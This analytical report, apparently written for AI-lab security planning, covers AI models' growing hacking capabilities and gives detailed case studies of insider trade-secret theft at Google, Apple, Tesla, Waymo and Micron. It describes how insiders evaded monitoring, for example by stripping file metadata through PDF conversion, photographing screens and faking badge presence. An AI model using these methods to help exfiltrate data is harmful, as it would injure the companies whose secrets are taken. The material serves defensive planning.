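RAND's scale assumes that skill is scarce. An OC2 attacker is one capable person, and few organisations other than states can assemble the 100 specialists of an OC4 operation. If an AI model can do some of the specialists' work, a weak attacker may be able to carry out operations that used to require a state.

OC2 attackers score 2 for finding and using an unknown software flaw, OC3 attackers 4 and OC4 attackers 5. A lone hacker at OC2 could buy a flaw instead, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give market prices from $10,000, the whole OC2 budget, to $2.5 million. In 2024 RAND marked the methods it thought could change very rapidly, including deceiving staff and attacking AI software, but it did not mark finding and using unknown software flaws.

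Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered dangerous enough to release only to selected organisations at first. It combines about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

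The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on record in May 2026 was 262 percent above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a program that other AI tools had already examined closely. Epoch AI still judged the model perhaps comparable to an elite security researcher at this task, which is more skill than an OC2 attacker has under RAND's definition.

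Models are also getting better at carrying out whole attacks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview completed one of AISI's simulated networks in three of ten attempts, when no other model had completed it. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that by 1 December two models had solved AISI's hardest network, which contained no planted flaw. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) called this a significant step up in capability.

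*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC warned on 24 November of a rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were combining automated hacking software with cheap open models, or with illegally resold access to other models. This made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. However, the NCSC said that the weaknesses they exploited were not new and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability.

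The tests measure what the best models can do, while the incidents show how attackers mostly use the models they can get. So far, AI seems to have helped weak attackers work faster and longer more than it has given them a state's level of skill. That could change quickly once better models are easy to obtain. Defenders benefit too. According to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, the NCSC's chief executive said that AI was helping companies find and fix flaws faster than ever. A lab benefits only if it installs the fixes before someone exploits the flaws.

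RAND's scores are for a single attempt, so a weak attacker can become dangerous just by trying repeatedly. A method with a 10 percent chance of success scores only 1, but an attacker who can easily make ten independent attempts has a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

AI can replace some of the people and time that RAND's definitions specify for each kind of attacker. It doesn't supply legal cover, access to a phone network or a candidate who has spent years preparing to be hired. A planner updating the 2024 scores should probably raise the OC2 score for unknown flaws and keep the score of 1 for planted candidates. The planner should also reconsider insiders, because RAND assumes they have access but little expertise, and a capable hacking model may supply the expertise.

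Skilled hacking is also becoming weaker evidence that a state is responsible. Suppose a lab thinks an intruder is four times as likely to be private as to be working for a state, and then learns that the intruder used an unknown software flaw. If state intruders are 20 times as likely as private ones to use such a flaw, the odds are now five to one that a state is behind the attack. If AI tools have reduced that ratio to four, the odds are even. Persistence is also weaker evidence, since automated software can keep trying with little human effort. An intruder who fails online and then approaches an employee in person is still more likely to come from an intelligence service, because approaching someone in person requires having someone nearby.

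## Insider theft at AI companies: the Google case and others

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, spent about a year copying internal documents on how the company builds its AI supercomputers. During that time he was looking for work in China and planning a company there. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of trade-secret theft and economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. The trial produced an unusually full record of what an insider did from month to month, so the case is a good test of whether the definitions of opportunistic and state-directed theft work in practice.

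### What Ding took

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its data centres, and the job gave him access to documents about the chips and machines in them. The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) sorts what he took into seven categories of trade secret. Three cover Google's Tensor Processing Units and the machines and software built around them, two cover its systems for linking thousands of graphics chips bought from another company, and two cover a custom network card that moves data quickly between machines. None of the categories includes model weights or training recipes.

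Ding copied text and screenshots from internal pages into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. This removed the author names and folder locations that Google's monitoring software used to recognise confidential files, according to a Google security employee whose testimony The Wire China reported. Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents totalling about 14,000 pages and argued that 105 of the documents contained trade secrets.

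The two sides disagreed about how useful the documents would be to a competitor. Prosecutors said they would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for an AI supercomputer, while a defence expert found it very implausible that anyone could use them to replicate Google's system, or even parts of it. The documents could well have saved a competitor some work without being enough to copy the whole system. The defence also argued that Google had not protected the documents properly. More than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The jury still found that the documents were trade secrets. A company that gives so many people access should nevertheless expect a few of them to be tempted to steal.

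### The Chinese ventures

Ding began talking to a recruiter in China in August 2020. The recruiter introduced him to six companies, with little success, and then to Yuan Ye, the chairman of Rongshu, a data-security start-up. Ding and Yuan spoke by video in May 2022. On 21 May Ding uploaded his first 129 files. In June Yuan offered him the job of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan (about $14,800) a month. By the end of July Ding had uploaded nearly 600 files.

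In August Yuan sent Ding a screenshot that mentioned Google's internal document library and asked him to tell Rongshu's staff about it. Ding suggested waiting until he was back in China. When Yuan asked about confidentiality, Ding replied that confidentiality covered the documents but not the knowledge of someone who had left the job. This is the closest anyone comes to asking Ding for Google's information in the messages The Wire China describes, and the request came from a businessman three months after the first upload.

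After OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, Rongshu's plans changed. By February 2023 Ding and Yuan were discussing a supercomputer for training large language models, and in April they pitched the idea to three venture capital firms. All three declined, and one wanted more detail on how the system would work. Prosecutors told the jury that Ding uploaded more documents when investors asked for technical detail, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026).

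Ding then left Rongshu to run his own company, Zhisuan, and applied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up incubator. Prosecutors alleged that he sent the incubator a video presenting Google's technology as his own product. They also alleged that he set up an email account in the name of a Google vice-president and used it to give himself a reference.

Chinese state bodies first appear in the case in autumn 2023. Ding told the head of MiraclePlus that Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, would co-invest 10 million yuan if certain conditions were met. He met officials from a government-sponsored technology zone in Chongqing, and Zhisuan and a university institute agreed to apply together for government projects. In November he told investors in Beijing that Zhisuan would replicate and upgrade Google's platform. His list of prospective customers included Sugon, a state-owned supercomputing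 company. Around early December he applied to a talent programme run by Shanghai's Xuhui district, promising to help China develop world-class computing infrastructure.

### How Google found out

Google had recorded the uploads, but nobody noticed them among about six million uploads and downloads a day. In early December 2023, its security team noticed that Ding had sent 66 more files to a personal account. When an investigator called him in China on 8 December, Ding said he had no other job and no plans to leave Google. He signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files, and the investigator closed the case without finding the earlier uploads.

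Ding had given his badge to an intern, who swiped it at the office to make it appear that Ding was there. Google had a system for detecting when an employee's badge and laptop were in different places, but it missed this.

In late December someone outside Google told the company about Ding's presentation in Beijing. Google cut off his access, searched his records and found the uploads. By then he had resigned and booked a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January 2024. The FBI searched his home on 6 January. Better monitoring might have caught him sooner, but his search for investors exposed him. An engineer passing documents to an intelligence service would have had no reason to advertise, so Google could not count on a similar tip in that case.

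### The two crimes

Prosecutors first charged Ding in March 2024 with trade-secret theft alone. The US Attorney at the time, Ismail Ramsey, said that Ding had been working "to enrich himself and two companies" in China, according to the Justice Department. Prosecutors added economic espionage in February 2025, with one count of each crime for each of the seven categories of secret. The two crimes cover nearly the same acts but require different states of mind, as the U.S. Code's *§ 1831. Economic espionage* and the section that follows it set out:

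| | Economic espionage (§ 1831) | Trade-secret theft (§ 1832) |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Knowingly stealing, copying, uploading, downloading or sending a trade secret without permission, or receiving or possessing one known to be stolen | The same |
| Who benefits | A foreign government, or a body or person acting for one; the thief must intend or know this | Anyone except the owner; the thief must intend this |
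| Kind of benefit | Any, including strategic or reputational | Economic |
| Harm to the owner | Not required | The thief must intend or know that the theft will injure the owner |
| Link to trade | Not required | The secret must relate to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce |
| Longest sentence per count | 15 years | 10 years |

A company can count as part of a foreign government under § 1831 if the government substantially owns, controls or sponsors it. According to the Justice Department's *1128. 18 U.S.C. § 1831 Element Four*, an archived manual for prosecutors, the test is whether the government directs the company's activities in practice, and a majority shareholding is not enough by itself. A theft meant to benefit Lingang or Sugon could therefore be economic espionage, but one meant only to benefit Zhisuan, a private start-up, could not.

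Ding asked the court to dismiss the espionage charges before the trial, arguing that no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. His argument had some support. The manual calls for evidence of government sponsorship or "coordinated intelligence activity" when the beneficiary is a business. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *23.14 Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)*, is meant for cases with evidence of intelligence activity that a foreign government sponsored or coordinated.

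Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the argument in 2025. He held that the text of § 1831 does not require a government to have had any part in the theft, or the thief to have handed anything over. He thought the prosecutors' evidence of intent, an internal Zhisuan memo about marketing to public universities and city governments, was enough for the charges to go ahead. But he already found it "dubious" that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese state rather than use an opportunity it offered him, according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025).

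### Conviction and acquittal

The jury took about three hours to find Ding guilty on all 14 counts. In the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, an FBI official said that Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government". That claim goes further than the verdict, because the jury did not have to find that anyone in the government had asked for the secrets.

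The espionage convictions ran into trouble because Ding uploaded the documents between May 2022 and spring 2023, but the evidence of his dealings with state bodies began in September 2023. In Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*, prosecutors answer that a reasonable jury could find that Ding planned to work with state bodies as early as May 2022. Chhabria found it very hard to infer what Ding intended in April from what he did in September or October.

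The judge seems to have been right about this, at least for the first uploads. In the summer of 2022 Ding was about to join a data-security start-up, and he and Yuan didn't settle on a supercomputer business until the following February. The prosecution's theory is more plausible for the uploads in April 2023, when the two men had such a business to pitch. But the investors they are known to have approached that month were venture capital firms, not government bodies.

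Prosecutors also pointed to December 2023, when Ding downloaded the stolen files from the cloud to his own laptop. By then he was seeking state customers and applying to the talent programme, so his intent would have been much easier to prove. Section 1831 also covers downloading and possessing stolen secrets. However, the indictment dated every espionage count between June 2022 and 17 April 2023, and Chhabria said prosecutors had never argued to the jury that the December download was a theft. At a hearing in May, he also doubted that the download could be a theft, because Ding was only moving files he had taken months earlier, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*.

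On 29 June 2026 Chhabria upheld the seven theft convictions. He found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On 20 August Chhabria acquitted Ding of economic espionage. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his main reasons. He found no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding intended to give trade secrets to anyone in it. At most, the evidence suggested that by late 2023 Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

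On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. The sentence also included nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). By 19 October Ding was appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). That month the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

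### The five questions applied to Ding

Ding started the theft. He had been looking for a job in China for nearly two years, and the uploads began in the month he first spoke to Yuan. Yuan may have encouraged him, but there is no sign that an official helped start the theft.

Ding also chose the target, from documents that his job let him read. What employers and investors wanted probably influenced his choice. One Chinese company had rejected him for lacking experience in developing graphics chips, and prosecutors linked later uploads to investors' questions. This fits someone trying to look more qualified than he was.

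Rongshu offered Ding a salary, and MiraclePlus invested in Zhisuan for a seven percent stake. The state money Ding hoped for, from Lingang and the talent programme, came up only after he had taken the trade secrets.

The trial did not show that anyone but Ding received the files, with the possible exception of the video of Google's technology, which a MiraclePlus executive watched. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had forwarded the secret documents, or even opened them after uploading them.

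After the attempt failed, Ding tried to log back in and deleted the PDF files from his work laptop. No second attempt on the same documents has become public. This is weak evidence that none occurred, because Google may not have noticed one or may not have disclosed it.

The theft was therefore opportunistic. It would have been state-encouraged if Ding had been counting on a talent award or a government contract when he copied the documents, but his known application came more than eighteen months after the first upload. The December download is harder to classify because he made it at about the time he applied.

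Prosecutors still had a reasonable case that the theft mattered to national security. Ding's investor presentation cited government policies that encouraged companies to build AI computing infrastructure, so the state had helped create the market he wanted to enter. If Zhisuan had succeeded, Google's designs could have reached Sugon or another state body without any official asking for them. Whatever Ding intended in 2022, this would have been a serious loss for a US government that wants to keep its lead in AI.

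### Why the verdict is a poor guide for a planner

Prosecutors have to prove what the thief intended, but a security planner needs to know who set the target and who will try again. If Ding had written in his notes in May 2022 that he would sell Google's designs to a state-owned company, prosecutors would have had the evidence they lacked, and the espionage convictions might have survived. Google would still have faced the same engineer with the same access, and nobody in the Chinese government might ever have heard of him.

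A theft can also be state-directed even if the thief's conduct doesn't meet the requirements of § 1831. An intelligence officer could pose as a consultant for a private investor and pay an engineer for a particular chip document. If the engineer believed the story, he would lack the intent or knowledge that § 1831 requires. A company would be wrong to relax because prosecutors had charged only trade-secret theft, since the intelligence service would still want the next document after the engineer lost his job.

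The messages between Ding and Yuan are more useful to someone planning security than the verdict is. In January 2023 Yuan asked Ding which "core people" he could bring into their team. A company that found such a message should check whether the recruiter or the start-up had approached anyone else on its staff. If an intelligence service had sent the message, the company would also need to look for intrusions into its network and approaches to its suppliers.

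A disorganised thief can still take a great deal from a company that isn't watching for what he does. According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the judge's ruling used the words "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in describing the evidence about the theft. Yet Google took nineteen months to discover the first uploads, and then only because of a tip.

### Cases without a Chinese buyer

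During early arguments over the espionage charges, Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. Two other disputes help show which features of Ding's case relate to China and which are common to insider cases.

In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had worked on its Grok models. xAI alleged that he copied confidential files to a personal system around the time he accepted a job at OpenAI and sold about $7 million of xAI shares. If that is true, the theft fits the opportunistic pattern at least as well as Ding's does. Li would have acted on his own initiative and taken files he could already access just before changing employers, and the company that might have benefited was also American.

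In September 2025 xAI also sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI's staff to obtain xAI's secrets. OpenAI denied this. In February 2026 a federal judge dismissed the complaint but allowed xAI to file a new one. xAI had made detailed allegations about several former employees, but had not alleged enough about what OpenAI itself had done. As in Ding's case, evidence that an employee took files does not show that the organisation he was joining asked for them, or even knew about them. A lab that loses files to a departing engineer therefore has to investigate the new employer's part separately. The measures that would stop the engineer from taking files are the same whether he is joining a company in San Francisco or Beijing.

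The Iran-related case is harder to classify. In February 2026 federal prosecutors charged three Silicon Valley engineers, two sisters and one sister's husband, with stealing trade secrets from Google and other technology companies, including material on processor security and cryptography. Prosecutors alleged that Google detected one sister's activity in August 2023 and revoked her access, and that she signed a statement that she had not shared confidential information. They also alleged that, the night before she and her husband later travelled to Iran, she photographed his work screen while it showed another company's secrets. According to prosecutors, a device linked to her opened the photographs in Iran.

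The charges are for trade-secret theft and obstruction of justice, not economic espionage, so prosecutors don't have to prove any intent to benefit the Iranian government. As with Ding, the foreign destination does not establish who wanted the information. But Ding's attempt ended when he lost his access, whereas one of the accused here allegedly went on to collect another company's secrets by another method after Google intervened. Such persistence is more typical of state-directed theft, though a family acting for itself could do the same. Google and the other companies would be wise to allow for both possibilities, and to check whether anyone else had sought the same processor designs.

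## Insider theft in autonomous driving at Apple, Tesla and others

Companies competed over self-driving cars before they competed over language models, and cases against engineers who moved between them produced a detailed court record. Five of these cases concern copying between 2015 and 2019. Three of the engineers had accepted jobs with Chinese car companies or their American subsidiaries, one had applied to such a company, and the fifth went to Uber. Two pleaded guilty, one settled a civil suit, and two faced criminal charges with no known outcome. No jury is known to have reached a verdict in any of the five, so the evidence has not been tested as it was in Linwei Ding's trial.

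### Three engineers on Apple's car project

Apple did not publicly acknowledge its car project, but by 2018 it had told about 5,000 of its 135,000 full-time employees about it, and about 2,700 could open at least one of the project's confidential databases.

Xiaolang Zhang, who designed circuit boards to process sensor data, was one of the 2,700. On 30 April 2018, just after paternity leave that included a trip to China, he told his supervisor that he was resigning to be near his sick mother. He then mentioned that he would work for Xpeng, a Chinese electric-car start-up. The supervisor found him evasive and called in security staff, who took his work devices and cut off his access.

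Apple then checked its logs. Zhang had generated 3,390 lines of activity in one database on 28 and 29 April, compared with 1,484 in the nine months to the end of March, according to FBI agent Eric Proudfoot's *Criminal Complaint* (2018). That is about 300 times his usual daily rate. Cameras had also recorded him leaving the project's labs that Saturday night with a large box. Zhang admitted sending files wirelessly to his wife's laptop, and he returned two circuit boards and a server he had taken before his leave. The laptop held 24 gigabytes of data that worried Apple, according to Fortune (2022).

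FBI agents arrested Zhang in July 2018 at San Jose airport, where he was about to fly to China. Prosecutors charged him with trade-secret theft over a single 25-page document of circuit-board schematics. JURIST's *Former Apple engineer pleads guilty to stealing self-driving car trade secrets* (2022) reports that he pleaded guilty to one count in August 2022. In February 2024 a judge sentenced him to 120 days in prison. Prosecutors had asked for a year, according to MacDailyNews' *Former Apple engineer who stole Project Titan trade secrets sentenced* (2024).

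Weibao Wang, a software engineer on the same project, had left Apple two weeks before Zhang resigned. Apple noticed his activity when it reviewed access logs in about May 2018. Zhang's case may have prompted the review, though prosecutors don't give a reason for it. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2023) alleges that Wang had accepted a job with the American subsidiary of a Chinese self-driving company in November 2017, more than four months before he gave notice. It accuses him of taking the project's entire source code in August 2016 and five more sets of material in April 2018. When the FBI searched his home in June 2018, he told the agents that he had no plans to travel. He bought a one-way ticket to Guangzhou the same evening and left before midnight. A grand jury indicted him in April 2023 on six counts of stealing or trying to steal trade secrets. By then, prosecutors believed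 he was working for a Chinese competitor.

A colleague exposed the third engineer, Jizhong Chen, in January 2019 after seeing him take photographs in a secure workspace with a wide-angle lens. Apple found more than 2,000 confidential files on his personal computer, along with photographs of his work screen, which he could take without its network monitoring detecting it. Chen said he had copied material as an "insurance policy" in case he lost his job, according to CNN's *Chinese engineer charged with stealing secret material from Apple* (2019). He had applied for jobs at two other companies, one of them a Chinese competitor. The FBI arrested him the day before his flight to China, and prosecutors charged him with trade-secret theft. He pleaded not guilty, according to Levant News' *Former Apple car engineer pleads guilty to trade secret theft* (2022), and still had no trial date in August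 2022.

### Tesla, Xpeng and a neutral reading of the code

Guangzhi Cao helped build the neural network behind Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Tesla gave only about 40 of its 45,000 employees, including Cao, access to the code used to train that network. In its *Complaint* (2019), Tesla accused him of backing up more than 300,000 files and directories to his personal iCloud account between March and December 2018, and of packing the Autopilot code into compressed archives in November, when he was looking for another job. By the end of that month he had at least a verbal offer from Xpeng. He gave notice on 3 January 2019 and left the next day. Tesla discovered the copying in late February and sued him in March for misappropriating trade secrets and breaching his contract. The suit was civil, so Cao did not face prison.

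Cao admitted the uploads but said he had done nothing with the files. He also said Tesla's managers routinely let staff keep sensitive work on personal devices. According to the law firm Steptoe, he testified that he had smashed a thumb drive of Tesla material with a hammer and flushed it down a toilet. Tesla called this account unbelievable.

Xpeng put Cao on leave on the day of the lawsuit and handed over his devices. Tesla never sued the company, but the court ordered Xpeng's American arm to let a neutral reviewer examine its driving code. The reviewer found no Tesla technology in it, according to InsideEVs' *Comparison Of Source Codes Proves Xpeng Didn't Use Tesla IP*. Tesla and Cao settled in April 2021. He apologised and made a payment, and the court papers recorded that he had kept the code inadvertently and not disclosed it to Xpeng, according to Ren's *Tesla drops lawsuit against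 former engineer, ending theft allegations*.

"Proves" is a little strong, because comparing two sets of code is better at finding copied passages than borrowed ideas, and an engineer who understands a method can write new code for it. Still, Tesla had two years and a court order to look for a transfer to Xpeng, and it settled without showing one.

### Waymo and Uber

Anthony Levandowski was more senior than the other four. He was a founding member of Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, and he ran its team for lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2019) alleges that by September 2015 he had decided to leave and start his own company, and that he was soon talking to Uber about investing in it or buying it. On 11 December he downloaded about 14,000 engineering files, and three days later he moved them to his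 own laptop. He resigned without notice on 27 January 2016. Uber bought his start-up, Otto, that year for $680 million, according to KQED's *Ex-Google Engineer Charged in Uber Self-Driving Theft Case*.

Waymo found out about the theft by luck. According to its *Complaint* (2017), a lidar supplier copied Waymo, apparently by mistake, on an email with drawings of an Uber circuit board that looked strikingly like Waymo's own. Waymo sued Uber in February 2017 and settled a year later for Uber shares worth $245 million. Uber maintained throughout that it had not used Waymo's secrets, according to Gizmodo.

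The judge in that suit took the unusual step of recommending a criminal investigation. In August 2019 a grand jury indicted Levandowski on 33 counts of stealing or trying to steal trade secrets. He pleaded guilty to one, admitting that he had taken an internal progress report to benefit himself and Uber. In August 2020 he was sentenced to 18 months in prison, a $95,000 fine and about $756,000 in restitution, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. The judge delayed the prison term because of the pandemic, and President Trump pardoned Levandowski in January 2021.

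### How close the copying came to departure

| Engineer | Link to a new employer | Notice given | Main copying, relative to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | Sought the Xpeng job while at Apple | 30 April 2018 | In the two days before |
| Wang (alleged) | Accepted an offer in November 2017 | 3 April 2018 | 11 to 15 days after, plus the source code 20 months before |
| Chen (alleged) | Had applied to two companies | None | Photographs less than two weeks before his arrest |
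| Cao | Had an offer by late November 2018 | 3 January 2019 | Backups for nine months before; archives made 51 to 62 days before |
| Levandowski | In talks with Uber from autumn 2015 | 27 January 2016 | 47 days before |

Most of the copying happened close to a departure, as the opportunistic model predicts. But it followed the job search more closely than the resignation, and employers often can't see a job search. A check of activity in the 30 days before notice would have caught Zhang's downloads but missed Levandowski's 14,000 files and Cao's archives. A 90-day check would have caught all three. Neither would have covered the source code that Wang allegedly took in 2016.

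The clustering also partly reflects how companies look for theft. Apple and Tesla examined these engineers' activity because the engineers had resigned or aroused suspicion. An employee who copies files in an ordinary month and stays in the job, as an agent of an intelligence service might, gives nobody a reason to check. This gap in detection matters, because Wang's employer apparently did not notice the alleged 2016 copying for nearly two years.

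The destinations also fit the opportunistic model. Four of the engineers were seeking ordinary jobs, and Levandowski was building a start-up to sell. The clearest sign that a stolen design reached a buyer's product is Waymo's disputed allegation against Uber, the American buyer. Xpeng said it had received nothing from Zhang and had dismissed him.

Engineers joining American companies followed the same pattern. In the week it sued Cao, Tesla also accused four former employees of taking logistics secrets to Zoox, a Californian start-up (Claims Journal, 2019). Di Liu, who had worked on Apple's Vision Pro headset, admitted in a settlement that he downloaded files as he left for Snap (9to5Mac, 2026). An employer that watched only people with offers from China would have missed both of these cases and Levandowski's.

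### Could a state have been behind it?

Prosecutors did not allege that a state directed the theft in any of the four criminal cases. All the charges were for trade-secret theft, not economic espionage. Some public descriptions went further. The US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Five Cases* presented Wang's charges as the work of a strike force against "hostile nation-states". The technology site TechSpot then described him as essentially a spy for the Chinese government.

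Chinese industrial policy helped make these engineers' knowledge valuable, which is one good argument for seeing the main threat as state-directed. The Made in China 2025 plan also covered new-energy vehicles, and a start-up in a favoured industry can more easily raise money to hire people from Apple and Tesla. This reasonably explains why some of the offers came from China, but it doesn't make the thefts state-encouraged, because the only known rewards were private. Chinese policy wasn't needed to create the market either, since Uber paid $680 million for Levandowski's company.

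The other reply is that court papers contain only what prosecutors chose to include. Proudfoot wrote that he had left out facts he did not need for the complaint, and Zhang's plea agreement is sealed. If the FBI had intercepted a message from an intelligence officer, prosecutors might well have kept it secret and charged the simpler crime. Guilty pleas make this easier because they avoid a trial, where the rest of the evidence might come out.

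Prosecutors also had reasons to mention a state link if they had one. In November 2018, the Justice Department announced its China Initiative, which gave priority to trade-secret cases (Caixin Global, 2019). Alongside Wang's case, the department's strike force brought one against Liming Li, an engineer who had worked on precision-measurement software. Prosecutors charged Li only with trade-secret theft, yet they described a folder on his work laptop labelled "ChinaGovernment" and his efforts to join the Thousand Talents Program. Li later pleaded guilty to possessing trade secrets (US Department of Justice, *Inland Empire Man Pleads Guilty to Possessing Trade Secrets*). Prosecutors gave no such detail about Zhang or Wang, which is some evidence that investigators had not found any, though an intelligence officer's involvement would be easier to hide than an application to a talent programme.

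The strongest apparent sign of state direction is that three cases arose at one Apple project within nine months. A state-directed campaign would be expected to make repeated attempts on the same target, and Apple would have been right to ask whether the three men had a common contact. But 5,000 people knew about the project, and several companies wanted its engineers, so three independent thefts would not be very surprising. Zhang's theft seems clearly opportunistic on the public evidence. Wang's is less certain, because he allegedly took the whole source code more than a year before accepting the new job. Prosecutors have not said whether he wanted a convenient working copy or was collecting material for someone.

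### What carries over to AI labs

The code that Tesla restricted to 40 people is the closest match to an AI lab's training recipe, because it was used to train a neural network. Restricting access shortened the list of suspects but could not stop someone with access from copying the code. Chen's alleged photographs are an even more direct warning, because one picture of a screen may be enough to capture a short but valuable insight.

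However, driving code is harder to reuse than many AI insights. Tesla's code relied on cameras and radar without lidar, and Tesla improved it using data from more than 500,000 cars. A competitor with different sensors and no such fleet would have had to adapt the code and find other data. A language-model developer can get much of its training text from the public internet, so if it has the necessary chips, it may be able to use a stolen training recipe sooner than a carmaker could use stolen driving code.

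Model weights are harder to steal this way. A two-terabyte weight file is more than 80 times the size of the 24 gigabytes Zhang took and would take that much longer to send. Zhang's job also required him to open documents like those he took, while few AI researchers need to open a weight file. If a lab keeps its weights out of ordinary working accounts, a departing engineer who copies everything they can access might therefore take the lab's best methods but none of its weights.

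Labs may also find it harder to learn what happened to stolen material. Waymo recognised its design on a circuit board, but a stolen training method may leave no visible trace in the finished model. Tesla was able to get Xpeng's code examined because Xpeng had an American subsidiary under the court's jurisdiction. A developer with no American presence could refuse such an examination.

The five cases are least informative about how often intelligence services will target AI labs. Frontier models are useful for hacking and intelligence analysis, so a government has more reason to order their theft than it had for Apple's circuit-board drawings. A lab can expect engineers like Zhang whatever governments do. No government is alleged to have ordered the thefts in these cases, but that is weak evidence that a lab will face only engineers like him.

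## Chipmaking secrets and Chinese state-backed firms

The engineers who left Google, Apple and Tesla were mostly joining or founding private companies. The two definitions are harder to apply to chipmaking, because some of the Chinese firms accused of receiving stolen designs had state owners or state funding. When such a firm obtains a competitor's secrets, people often say that China stole them. They may mean that the state owns part of the firm, wants the technology, or ordered the theft. Each of these can be true without the others, and a theft is state-directed only if the state ordered it or paid for the theft itself.

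Two of the three main cases concern DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. DRAM is also used in high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips depend on. To make DRAM, a company needs a process recipe that lists several hundred manufacturing steps in order, with the equipment and settings for each.

### Micron, UMC and Fujian Jinhua

Micron is the only American company that makes DRAM. Stephen Chen ran its subsidiary in Taiwan until July 2015, then moved almost immediately to UMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer that made chips to other companies' designs and had never made DRAM. There he arranged a deal with Fujian Jinhua, a new Chinese company. Jinhua would pay UMC to develop DRAM technology, the two would share it, and Jinhua would mass-produce the chips. Chen also recruited former colleagues from Micron. One of them, Kenny Wang, downloaded more than 900 confidential files before leaving Micron,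 according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *PRC State-Owned Company, Taiwan Company, and Three Individuals Charged With Economic Espionage*.

UMC later admitted, in a plea agreement summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Taiwan Company Pleads Guilty to Trade Secret Theft in Criminal Case*, that its IT department had found Micron's material on the computer of another recruit, J.T. Ho. Chen then approved two laptops that were not connected to the company network, so that staff could keep using the material without the IT department noticing. Wang used one Micron file to adjust UMC's design rules for the memory. When Taiwanese authorities searched the offices, Ho and Wang asked a colleague to hide papers, USB drives and a laptop. The same month, Chen became president of Jinhua.

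Micron sued Jinhua in 2017. In July 2018 China barred the sale of some Micron products over alleged infringement, as bit-tech (2018) reported. A few months later the US government put Jinhua on a list of firms that cannot buy American components or software, according to GDN Online's *Chinese firm Fujian Jinhua cleared of US allegations*. Prosecutors then charged UMC, Jinhua and the three engineers with conspiring to commit economic espionage.

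In October 2020 UMC pleaded guilty to a lesser crime, one count of receiving and possessing a stolen trade secret. It paid a $60 million fine, accepted three years' probation and agreed to help prosecute Jinhua. In return, prosecutors dropped the espionage charge against it, according to EMSNow's *UMC and US Department of Justice reach Plea Agreement*. Micron and Jinhua settled their own lawsuits in December 2023. Two months later Judge Maxine Chesney, who tried the criminal case without a jury, acquitted Jinhua, concluding that prosecutors had not proved the company misappropriated Micron's data, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese chip maker cleared of spying charges*.

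The acquittal doesn't contradict UMC's plea. UMC admitted that it had held a stolen secret and that its engineers had used Micron's files, but prosecutors still had to prove Jinhua's part. They could not show that Jinhua took the secrets, though its ownership gave them a much better link to a government than prosecutors had in Linwei Ding's case. The jury convicted Ding of both theft and economic espionage, but the judge later threw out the espionage convictions for lack of proof that he knew or intended that a government would benefit.

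The Chinese state clearly owned Jinhua and wanted the technology. The Justice Department described the company as state-owned, funded entirely by the Chinese government and created in February 2016 solely to develop and make DRAM, which China's State Council had already named a national economic priority. But in its accounts of the charges and the plea, the department mentions no official who asked for Micron's files. Chen left Micron seven months before Jinhua existed, so the company cannot have prompted his move, though the people planning the company could have.

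The admitted facts best fit state-encouraged theft by UMC. State money was available to anyone who could deliver DRAM technology, and UMC's engineers used Micron's work to deliver it sooner. If Jinhua's managers had been acting for the government and had knowingly paid for Micron's files, the theft would have been state-directed.

### Samsung and CXMT

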